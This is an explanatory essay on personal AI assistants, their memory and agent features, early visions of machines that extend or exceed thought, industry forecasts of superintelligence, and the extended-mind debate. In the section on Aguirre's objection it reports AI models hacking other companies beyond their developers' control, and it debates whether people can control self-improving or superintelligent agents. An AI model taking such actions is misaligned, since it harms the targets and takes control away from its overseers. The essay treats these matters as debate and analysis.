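# Whether Personal AI Assistants Will Extend Human Thinking, and What That Means for User Autonomy

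## Background: personal assistants and the idea of machines that extend thought

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that one person uses across many tasks and that keeps information about that person. People use assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to draft letters, look things up, plan trips and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. Some technology executives and philosophers expect that an assistant that knows its user well will become part of how that user thinks, and that AI will come to surpass human intelligence. Both ideas are much older than these products. Between 1945 and 1965, a few American and British researchers proposed machines that would strengthen human thought and machines that would exceed it, and one of them expected the first kind to give way to the second.

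### The parts of an assistant

An assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, computes which small piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. Training shapes tendencies such as the model's tone, the length of its replies, and how readily it contradicts the user, but it does not supply information about individual ordinary users. The same model serves millions of people, and whatever makes it personal has to reach it as text while it is running.

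That text must fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. According to Blashki (2026), in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, early language models had windows of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, a few pages of print, while current ones have windows of up to one or two million, enough for whole books or months of conversation.

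An assistant needs stored memory to carry anything from Monday's conversation into Tuesday's, however large its context window. This memory is information about the user that the assistant keeps between conversations and feeds back to the model. ChatGPT's version has changed a good deal in two years, according to *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, the system wrote a short note each time a user asked it to remember something, such as "remember that I'm vegetarian". In April 2025 the company added a process called Dreaming, which reviews past chats in the background and selects and organizes information relevant to the user, even if the user hasn't asked it to. A newer version of that process became the basis of the whole memory system in June 2026. OpenAI wants it to carry useful context forward,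 respect the user's preferences and limits, and keep itself up to date, so that a note that the user is moving next month should eventually become a note that the user has moved. The company started with paying users in the United States and planned to include free users within weeks, according to Gangwar's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026).

Google's assistant, Gemini, keeps a similar record. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes a feature that lets users see and edit what Gemini remembers from their conversations. Emirates 24|7's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) lists its categories, which include important relationships, professional background and projects, and travel and devices.

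The remaining parts let the assistant act outside the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* record that from August 2026 paying users could have ChatGPT respond whenever a new message arrives in their Gmail account or in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. It can also work on some websites after the user has signed in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. An assistant is working as an agent when it carries out several steps towards a goal it was given, including actions in other software. Some actions need the user's approval first. Google's comparable feature, Tasks in Gemini, works with the company's mail, calendar and document programs. In November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the feature was now free in six countries.

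### One request, step by step

Suppose a tenant types only "help me answer my landlord". The request leaves out the landlord's name, the subject and what the tenant wants, so the assistant's software builds a longer text around it before the model processes it. The software adds the company's standing instructions, which cover matters such as tone and prohibited topics. It also adds entries from stored memory, for example that the tenant rents a two-room flat, has just changed jobs and dislikes confrontation. The request comes last.

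The model first uses this text to generate a search of the tenant's mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context window: the landlord's email raising the rent by 12 per cent from January, and the tenancy agreement from two years ago. The model then writes a draft. If the tenant has let it act as an agent, it can also put the draft into the mail program, wait for approval, send it and enter the landlord's deadline in the calendar.

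The tenant's own information enters through the request, the stored memory and the mailbox. The model's tendencies enter in between, where they are harder to see. The search terms it generates determine whether the tenancy agreement turns up. The background process, not the tenant, wrote the entry about confrontation, and may have based it on two remarks about a difficult colleague. Nothing in the mailbox settles whether the tenant should accept the increase, ask for a smaller one or dispute it. If the tenant has not said, the model writes the kind of letter its training made likely, perhaps a courteous request for a compromise. The finished draft doesn't show which parts came from the tenant's life and which came from the model.

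Occasionally, the boundary between user and assistant becomes noticeable. Blashki, a physician at the University of Melbourne, once asked an assistant a routine clinical question about a child's rash. The assistant gave a sensible answer, then asked whether the question was about a patient or one of Blashki's grandchildren. Blashki has grandchildren but had not mentioned them in the question.

### Machines that strengthen thought

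The idea of a private machine that holds a person's records and helps them think goes back at least to Vannevar Bush's *As We May Think* (July 1945). Bush, who had directed the US government's wartime research office, was worried that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could find, let alone read. He noted that Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics had gone unused for a generation because Mendel's publication did not reach the few people able to build on it.

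Bush's remedy was an imaginary desk called the memex. It would store all of its owner's books, records and letters on microfilm and project them onto screens, and Bush described it as "an enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". Libraries file things by letter or number, but the mind works by association, and Bush wanted the memex to imitate the mind. Its owner could link any two items by pressing a key, so that either would later call up the other, and a series of links formed a "trail". Bush pictured an owner who wonders why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. The owner links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity and adds a page of analysis. Years later, while talking with a friend, the owner calls up the trail and gives the friend a copy.

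The owner of a memex makes every link by hand, unlike the user of an assistant whose background process picks out what to remember. Leaving the links to the owner fits the limit that Bush set on the machine. He was willing to hand over repetitive thought, including arithmetic and even formal logic, but wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". Part of the benefit to the owner would be the "privilege of forgetting" whatever the memex could bring back on demand.

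Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, made the digital computer central to the idea of extending thought. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to and solve it. His example was an architect working at a screen three feet on a side. The architect decides what to try, and a computer, called the "clerk", works out what would follow. It draws the excavation in a hillside, shows the building from the road and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

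Engelbart's scheme had four "augmentation means": artifacts, including machines; language, meaning the concepts and symbols a person thinks with; methodology, the procedures a person uses to work on a problem; and training in the use of the other three. He expected a change in one to lead to changes in the others. For example, a typewriter that could quickly copy and rearrange old passages would save typing, but it would also change how a writer worked. Because the draft would be easy to reorder, the writer could put thoughts down in any order and follow more complicated ones.

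Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He then accepted it with the qualification that the person's native intelligence does not change, and that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained human with tools, language and methods.

### Machines that exceed it

In October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a talk in Los Angeles that grew into *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper about a very different machine from Engelbart's. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

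Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, which appears in the full text reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

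Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He had been less optimistic about the outcome a few years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

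J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had already combined the two ideas in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that between the fig tree and the particular insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, and neither species can live without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together that closely, with the computer helping to formulate problems as well as solve them.

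Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partner came from his own working hours, which he tracked in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He knew that a sample of one was inadequate, and hoped that he was not typical. But the exercise suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

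Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of what it does, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking "to machines alone". Symbiosis between people and computers was for the time before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980, which Licklider reckoned left five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it. He allowed that the "15 may be 10 or 500", but he expected those years to be intellectually the most creative in human history.

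Licklider did not want people to work as they did in some large automated systems of the 1950s, where the remaining human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He wrote that these operators were there "more to help than to be helped", and he did not consider these systems symbiotic.

### Offloading and autonomy

Psychologists now use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work, such as the kind that filled Licklider's days, to something outside the head. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the definition researchers still use, "the use of physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" in order to reduce the mental effort. The action can be as slight as tilting one's head to read a sideways word. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions like that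 one, or counting on the fingers, which change nothing in the surroundings, from actions that alter an object, such as writing a note.

Writing is the oldest familiar technology for offloading mental work. A shopping list takes over remembering, a calculator does the arithmetic, and satellite navigation finds the route, but the person still has to decide what to buy, know which sum to work out, and choose the destination. A tenant who uses an assistant to respond to a rent increase can hand over more, since the model will supply a position as readily as the wording. The term "offloading" describes what a person does with a task and leaves open whether the aid becomes part of the person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some aids can.

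A tenant who lets an assistant choose the position as well as the wording may give up some autonomy. Autonomy means governing one's beliefs, choices and actions by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, uses a shorter definition from the psychology of motivation, "volitional, self-endorsed action".

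## What is predicted, and how to split it into claims that can be checked

Licklider expected people and computers to think together for a while, after which the machines would think alone. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and a researcher at Google, expects roughly the reverse. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that people will then keep up with it by joining it. During the 2030s, they would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, the connection would have made their minds millions of times more powerful, which Kurzweil calls "the Singularity". AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a rival.

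Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, and he still held to it in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news article on itmania.hu. What has to happen by then is less clear, so two people could look at the same AI in 2030 and disagree about whether he was right. The book uses the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who exchange text with it can't tell it from a human. In a Guardian interview quoted by ZME Science, Kurzweil used a different standard, the ability of the most skilled humans in a given field. He expected AI to meet it "in most respects" by 2029, but allowed a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

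Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said more about the assistant than about brains. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), an interview before an audience, he described his ideal as a very small model that could reason over a trillion tokens at once, with the user's "whole life" in its context window. That would include every conversation the user had ever had, every book and email they had read, and everything they had looked at. Altman said OpenAI could not build this yet. Even a window of two million tokens would have to grow 500,000-fold. Someone who heard speech every waking hour for 80 years would hear about four billion words, which would leave most of the trillion tokens for what they had seen.

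In late 2025, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that do things people cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reports that he could also imagine AI doing 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future". Taken literally, the 2030 forecast is very easy to meet, since a pocket calculator does things that people cannot. Altman gave a better test in the same interview, when he said he would start to speak of superintelligence once AI made scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own.

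By December 2026 Sam Altman was telling a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", though he would not make a confident prediction even about 2029. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, explains the word as the point at which AI advances so fast that humans can no longer control or understand it. Kurzweil uses it for the point at which people have greatly expanded their own intelligence, and he expects them to do so quickly enough to adapt. Altman and Kurzweil may therefore be predicting different futures, in which case their predictions don't support each other.

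### Extension and delegation

Altman has not always wanted an assistant that merges with its user. In *Sam Altman Says AI Will Be Like a Super Smart Person*, Al-Sibai quotes a 2024 interview in which he hoped for a "super-competent colleague" who knows every email and conversation of his life "but doesn't feel like an extension".

A tenant disputing a rent increase would do less thinking than before if their assistant worked like a colleague, and more if it worked as an extension of their own mind. With a colleague, the tenant says what they want and next hears that the landlord has settled for 6 per cent instead of 12. The delegation has gone well if the tenant never had to open the tenancy agreement. With an extension, the tenant would argue the case with the landlord by phone, and the relevant clause and the rents of similar flats nearby would come to mind during the call.

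Kurzweil clearly predicts extension. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed on the LifeArchitect.ai page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that people in the 2030s won't know whether an answer came from their biological brain or from the AI attached to it. In an October 2024 interview on the same page, he conceded that a language model today "doesn't seem like it's ourselves" and seems like somebody else. Kurzweil regards this as a shortcoming of present technology, but it is close to what Altman had asked for a few months earlier. The assistant with a trillion tokens could turn out to be either a colleague or an enlarged memory, because a complete record of someone's life would be equally useful to both.

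A forecaster therefore needs to say whether they expect AI that acts as a delegate or AI that extends a person's thinking. Companies could deliver excellent delegates by 2030 and never produce an assistant that people experience as part of their own thought. Extension may also require less than Kurzweil supposes. He ties it to a direct link with the brain, but Clark and Chalmers argued that it can happen without an implant, and Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI.

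Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) sets Kurzweil's remark that "We expand how we think" beside the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that, after enough changes to the brain, "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, merging with AI through an implant could produce a far more capable thinker without extending the mind of the person who chose it. Her warning concerns radical changes to the brain, so it hardly applies to an assistant on a phone.

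### An agent for everyone

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 30, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to bring everyone "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that each person directs towards their own goals. He wrote that the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply", and that people would reach it through devices such as glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. By contrast, he wrote, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

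A year later, Zuckerberg added a number and a date to his prediction, saying that billions of people will have a personal AI agent within five years, or by the middle of 2031 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*). Meta has also launched an agent, Muse, that can send emails and make payments through other apps. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*, the plan is part of an attempt to find revenue beyond advertising.

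All three forecasters stand to gain if people believe them. Altman sells subscriptions to the assistant he describes, and Kurzweil advises Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces. That does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to look at the argument rather than the confidence. Zuckerberg has published the fullest one, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 10, 2026. Its main steps are these:

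1. People hold different values and would make different trade-offs between them.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. If each person has a superintelligent agent, each person can direct it towards their own goals.
4. People with such agents will check one another, and will also check companies and governments.
5. Therefore the best and most realistic path is to give superintelligence to everyone.

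The claim about values is hard to dispute, and Zuckerberg's competitors accept much of what he concludes from it. Altman asks "aligned to whose values?" in the Fortune collection, and an October 2026 Cheeky Pint podcast is titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. But one system's failure to please everybody is not enough reason to prefer billions of systems. A country's laws also put some values ahead of others, and people who disagree still live under them because they can vote on the laws and because many things are left unregulated. A shared AI system with narrow powers might be tolerable for the same reasons, and so might a decision not to build superintelligence.

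Zuckerberg supports the idea of mutual checks with a thought experiment about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other. The example is persuasive partly because courts already have judges and rules of evidence, which do not come from the lawyers. It also assumes that the lawyers are equally good, but the essay proposes a free version for everybody and an auction in which people can buy more computing power. A landlord with 500 flats could outbid a tenant for that computing power, which would bring back the imbalance Zuckerberg wants to remove.

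He makes the same argument about computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems, and all of them would become safer. This holds only if repairs keep up with attacks, and an attacker needs just one unrepaired hole. On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg relies on something stronger than balance, because he writes that society must ensure that those who keep bad actors in check always have more power and resources than the bad actors do.

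### Aguirre's objection

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, rejected the whole plan. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune on August 11, he asks what makes Meta think that it or anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He calls Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He instead proposes AI tools that people can control, with governments arranging a pause in the development of advanced AI.

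Aguirre objects to the third step, that each person can direct an agent far more capable than they are. He can accept that people's values differ, and he doesn't need to defend a single superintelligence, which would be just as hard to control. If the third step is false and the fourth is true, billions of agents would keep one another from taking over, but they wouldn't be acting on anyone's behalf, and people would have no part in even a perfect balance of power.

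Aguirre's evidence is that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. These incidents show that developers failed to control their own models despite having full access to them, and ordinary users have fewer means of control. The incidents don't show that control is impossible. But Zuckerberg's argument depends on control being possible, and the essay offers little support for this beyond predicting that people will refuse agents they don't trust.

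Zuckerberg gives up the premise for AI that improves itself, which he writes is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He thinks that a lab which refuses to run such a system will fall behind. He also supposes that the system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. With that gain, a system using 1 per cent of the world's computing power would have slightly more intelligence than the other 99 per cent combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to keep the large majority of it working for people. That helps only if people's agents get the hundredfold gain too, because otherwise they could have most of the hardware without having most of the intelligence.

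Altman has moved somewhat closer to Aguirre's view. In the December podcast, Sanders reports, he said governments would need to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, since things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control". He does not expect the limit to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". Zuckerberg and Aguirre fear a similar outcome. The 2025 letter warned that superintelligence could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Zuckerberg thinks the outcome depends on who controls the technology, while Aguirre thinks nobody controls it beyond a certain level of capability.

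Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, made a narrower criticism in the same Associated Press report. Lane agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. This criticism also weakens the argument from mutual checks, because a billion agents from one company may share the same blind spots and so fail to check one another independently. Zuckerberg partly concedes this when he writes that several labs whose models have different values would strengthen the balance.

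### Six claims

The forecast that people and AI will advance together contains at least six claims. Each needs its own evidence, and some could be true while others are false. The disagreement between Zuckerberg and Aguirre depends on a single step, which is easy to miss when the forecast is treated as a whole.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant becomes part of the person's thinking | The person relies on it as readily as on memory, and a defensible account of what a mind is allows that to be enough | The person treats its answers as someone else's advice, or it does the work in steps the person takes no part in |
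| AI surpasses human intelligence | Models outdo the best people across most fields, on tests that the forecaster chose beforehand | Skilled people still do better in large areas of intellectual work, and the gap is not closing |
| The person with the assistant performs better | In trials that assign the assistant at random, people who get it do better work than people who don't | The gain disappears after counting errors and the time spent on checking |
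| The person keeps the ability to think unaided | After months of use, people without the assistant do as well as similar people who never had it | They do worse than those people, or never acquire skills that the others acquire |
| Choices remain the person's own | People still stand by their reasons after learning how the assistant influenced them | A change in the assistant's wording or suggestions shifts their choices without their noticing |
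| The person controls the assistant | The person can inspect it, correct it, stop it and leave it, and it follows their instructions when its maker would prefer otherwise | It acts outside its instructions, or the company can change its behaviour against the person's wishes |

Zuckerberg's prediction that billions of people will have an agent by 2031 is the easiest forecast to check, but it isn't in the table because it is about adoption and could come true even if all six claims are false.

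The whole prediction can't be more likely than its least likely claim. A forecaster who is 95 per cent sure that AI will surpass human intelligence, but gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will keep their unaided abilities, can't give more than a 30 per cent chance to both. Multiplying all six probabilities together works only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, because the claims affect one another. On Aguirre's view, for example, if AI surpasses human intelligence, the person is less likely to control the assistant.

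An AI assistant can also become part of someone's thinking without being under that person's control. A review of Kurzweil's book for the Cato Institute raises the worry that governments will use AI to surveil and censor their own people. An implant linked to the cloud might pass every test for being part of a mind while a government official reads its traffic.

Someone who accepts the claim about extension may reject tests of unaided ability as a measure of what a person can do. If the assistant really is part of the person's mind, taking it away for a test is like testing the memory of someone with a brain injury. The result would still matter to people who lose access to the assistant, for example when their subscription lapses.

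### Evidence for one claim, used for another

Suppose the tenant's assistant gets the rent increase down from 12 per cent to 6, and tenants who write their own letters usually get nothing. That is evidence that a person performs better with an assistant, but it leaves open whether the tenant could now write such a letter alone. If the tenant would rather have paid the 12 per cent and stayed friendly with the landlord, and agreed to the letter only because the draft was already on the screen, the same result counts against the claim that choices remain the person's own.

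Kurzweil's forecast makes a similar jump on a larger scale. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had based most of his predictions on one chart of how much computing a dollar buys. The price of computing has fallen steeply. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how his 2005 book extends the trend to 2045. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. The world would then be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year.

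AI Impacts finds gaps in this even as an argument about machine intelligence. Kurzweil never compares software progress with hardware progress, and it is unclear why the turning point should come at a billion times human capacity rather than much earlier. His estimate of the brain's computing capacity also varies. The book's total works out to about 10¹⁶ computations per second per person, but on Science Friday he said a trillion (10¹²) would be enough to match what humans can do.

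The calculation gives even less support to the prediction of a merger, because nothing in it connects computing power to anyone's brain. That connection depends on surgery, on tiny robots that nobody has built, and on whether people want them. The price of computing could fall on schedule and people in 2045 could still be typing questions into their phones. Kurzweil replies that the phone already "extends our brains" and that almost everyone carries one. But people also carry keys because they are useful, so the fact that they carry phones doesn't show that phones extend their brains.

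Reliance is especially easy to misread. In the 2025 interview, Altman said that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking" ChatGPT, and that it knew about everyone in their lives. He gave no figures. If he is right, this lends some support to the idea that ChatGPT extends their thinking, since people also consult their own memory before they decide. It isn't evidence that they make better decisions, because Altman didn't compare them with people who hadn't asked. It also doesn't show whether they decide for themselves, just as the number of times a student calls a parent for advice doesn't show whether the student weighs the advice or obeys it.

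Another of Altman's stories involves both performance with an assistant and ability without one. In the Cheeky Pint interview, he recalled a day when Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, stopped working inside the company. His host joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman replied, but the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't. How much code the engineers produce on a normal day would be useful evidence of their performance with Codex, but not of what they could do without it. The outage isn't a good test of their ability to work without Codex either, because an engineer who stops work for an hour may just be waiting for the tool to come back.

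Zuckerberg's essay contains the most consequential mistake of this kind. He argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so billions of people will adopt agents only once the labs have solved alignment, by which he means getting agents to share each user's goals. Adoption by billions would therefore show that the problem is solved. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the agents people trust deserve that trust. Users can easily tell whether an agent booked the right train, but not whether it favors one train company because that company pays it to. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram without having established whose goals the feed serves. To find out whether people control their assistants, someone would have to examine cases where the user and the company want different things, and see which of them the assistant follows.

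## Deciding whether an assistant counts as part of a person's mind

An assistant has to do more than be available to count as part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) set out the other conditions in *The Extended Mind*. They argue that some of a person's thinking, and even some of their beliefs, can be partly outside the body. This is a stronger claim than that people think better with tools, which hardly anyone denies.

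### From a falling block to a belief

The argument starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape in their head or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to choose the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit.

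Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems as much a part of the player's thinking as ordinary mental rotation. But the button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. That difference can't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull. The resulting rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. By this principle, the direct link to the brain that Kurzweil expects might make the connection faster, but its position inside the head would have no bearing on whether it was part of a person's thinking.

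Clark and Chalmers use two imaginary museum-goers to answer a critic who might accept all this about rotating shapes but still insist that beliefs are in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

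Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They find this "one step too many", since every explanation of what Otto does would then have to mention the notebook, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing in their heads differs.

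Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could get drunk, and she loses access to her memories every night when she falls asleep. Clark and Chalmers therefore ask for reliable access, not perfect access. They identify four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- **Easy access:** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
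- **Automatic endorsement:** He accepts the information as soon as he retrieves it.
- **Past endorsement:** He consciously accepted it at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three criteria crucial but call the fourth, past conscious endorsement, "arguable", since a person might acquire a belief without consciously accepting it, for example through subliminal perception. Whether past endorsement is required matters little for Otto, who wrote every line of his notebook, but it matters a great deal for people whose assistants compose new text.

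### Connection, support and the whole internet

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a person's thinking from its connection to that person. The same inference fails for the nerve cells that lead into a muscle, which make it contract but are not part of it.

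Adams and Aizawa say that one needs an account of what makes any process thinking, which they call a "mark of the cognitive". They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, doesn't come from convention. It must also work the way psychologists find that brains work, for instance by following the known laws of memory. Ink in a notebook meets neither condition. They accept that thinking could happen outside the brain in principle, but hold that it doesn't.

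Clark replied that not everything in a thought needs a meaning of its own, since people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, which have their meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that they never said everything did, and that a convention about circles on paper doesn't explain how a mental image gets its meaning. Clark also suggested that a single theory of how information is stored, transformed and retrieved might one day cover both Otto's notebook and his brain. Adams and Aizawa respond that DVD players also process information, but can't handle language or recognise faces as brains do, because they process it differently.

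That last argument is weaker now that phones recognise faces and language models handle language. Adams and Aizawa could still say that these machines work on different principles from brains, but they can no longer cite these two abilities as evidence. Other philosophers accept the difference but deny that it matters. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of theories on which outside tools become part of thinking because they complement the brain, not because they resemble it. Otto's notebook, for example, is useful to him because it doesn't forget things as people do.

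The charge of confusing being connected to a mind with being part of it is also weaker against Clark and Chalmers, because their argument relies on how the notebook's contents guide Otto's actions, which is more than a connection. The charge applies fully to anyone who argues that ChatGPT is part of its users' minds simply because they use it all day.

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) offers a rival explanation of the same facts. On his view, tools and surroundings are scaffolding, outside support that helps a person think without being part of their mind. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. Your brain can look for the one thing in view that is alive, instead of comparing everything with a stored picture of your friend. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of your mind. Rupert argues that if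 scaffolding explains everything that extension explains, researchers should prefer it because it requires less revision of what they already believe. The need to study a person's tools to understand their thinking doesn't show that the tools are part of that thinking. Understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires studying the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

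Both sides claim to have the simpler theory. Rupert keeps the familiar boundary around the person, while Clark and Chalmers explain what Otto does in one fewer step. They can leave his notebook out of the explanation and still predict where he will walk, because the notebook changes only when he writes in it. An assistant is much harder to leave out. To predict what a tenant will do after asking one about a rent increase, we would need to know which version of the model replied, what it found in the mailbox and how it phrased the answer. The assistant has to stay in the explanation as a separate item, which favours Rupert's account for much of what assistants do.

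Critics also object that if a notebook can be part of the mind, the telephone directory or the whole internet could be too. Chalmers has accepted some expansion beyond the notebook, and UnHerd's *Is your smartphone making you stupid?*, a critical column, quotes him as writing of his iPhone that "Parts of it have become parts of me." In 1998, he and Clark thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Few people fitted that description then, but the young people who, according to Altman, don't make life decisions without asking ChatGPT might fit it now.

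Requiring past endorsement would still exclude the internet from a person's mind, because nobody has read and accepted all of it. But Clark and Chalmers are least committed to this condition. If it is dropped, a sufficiently trusting user already believes whatever the assistant would say if asked, whereas keeping it means that nothing new the assistant composes can be among the user's beliefs until the user has considered it.

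### Three cases

Suppose the tenant from the earlier examples uses three systems. The first is a note store that returns exactly what the tenant typed. The second is an assistant with stored memory that drafts replies to the landlord. The third is an agent that the tenant has told to keep the flat's contents insured, and it chooses and pays for a policy on its own.

| Condition | Note store | Assistant that drafts replies | Agent that buys insurance |
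|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met, if the tenant rarely deals with the flat without looking there | Met, if nearly all letters go through it | Not met: the tenant doesn't consult it before acting, because it acts instead |
| Easy access | Met, while the phone works | Partly met: a draft arrives in seconds, but software picks the memories behind it | Not met at the time of the purchase; the tenant sees a receipt later |
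| Automatic endorsement | Met: the tenant trusts their own notes | Met only if the tenant sends drafts without judging them | Not met: the tenant has no answer in front of them to accept |
| Past endorsement | Met: the tenant wrote the notes and believed them | Met for facts the tenant asked it to save, but not for entries it inferred or sentences it composed | Met for the wish to be insured, but not for the choice of insurer |

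The note store is like Otto's notebook with a search box, so anyone who accepts that the notebook is part of Otto's mind should accept that the store is part of the tenant's. This holds only while the store returns the tenant's own words. If the tenant wrote "landlord says he'll look at the boiler" and a new summary feature turned this into "boiler repair agreed", the tenant would be reading something they never believed and thinking they had written it.

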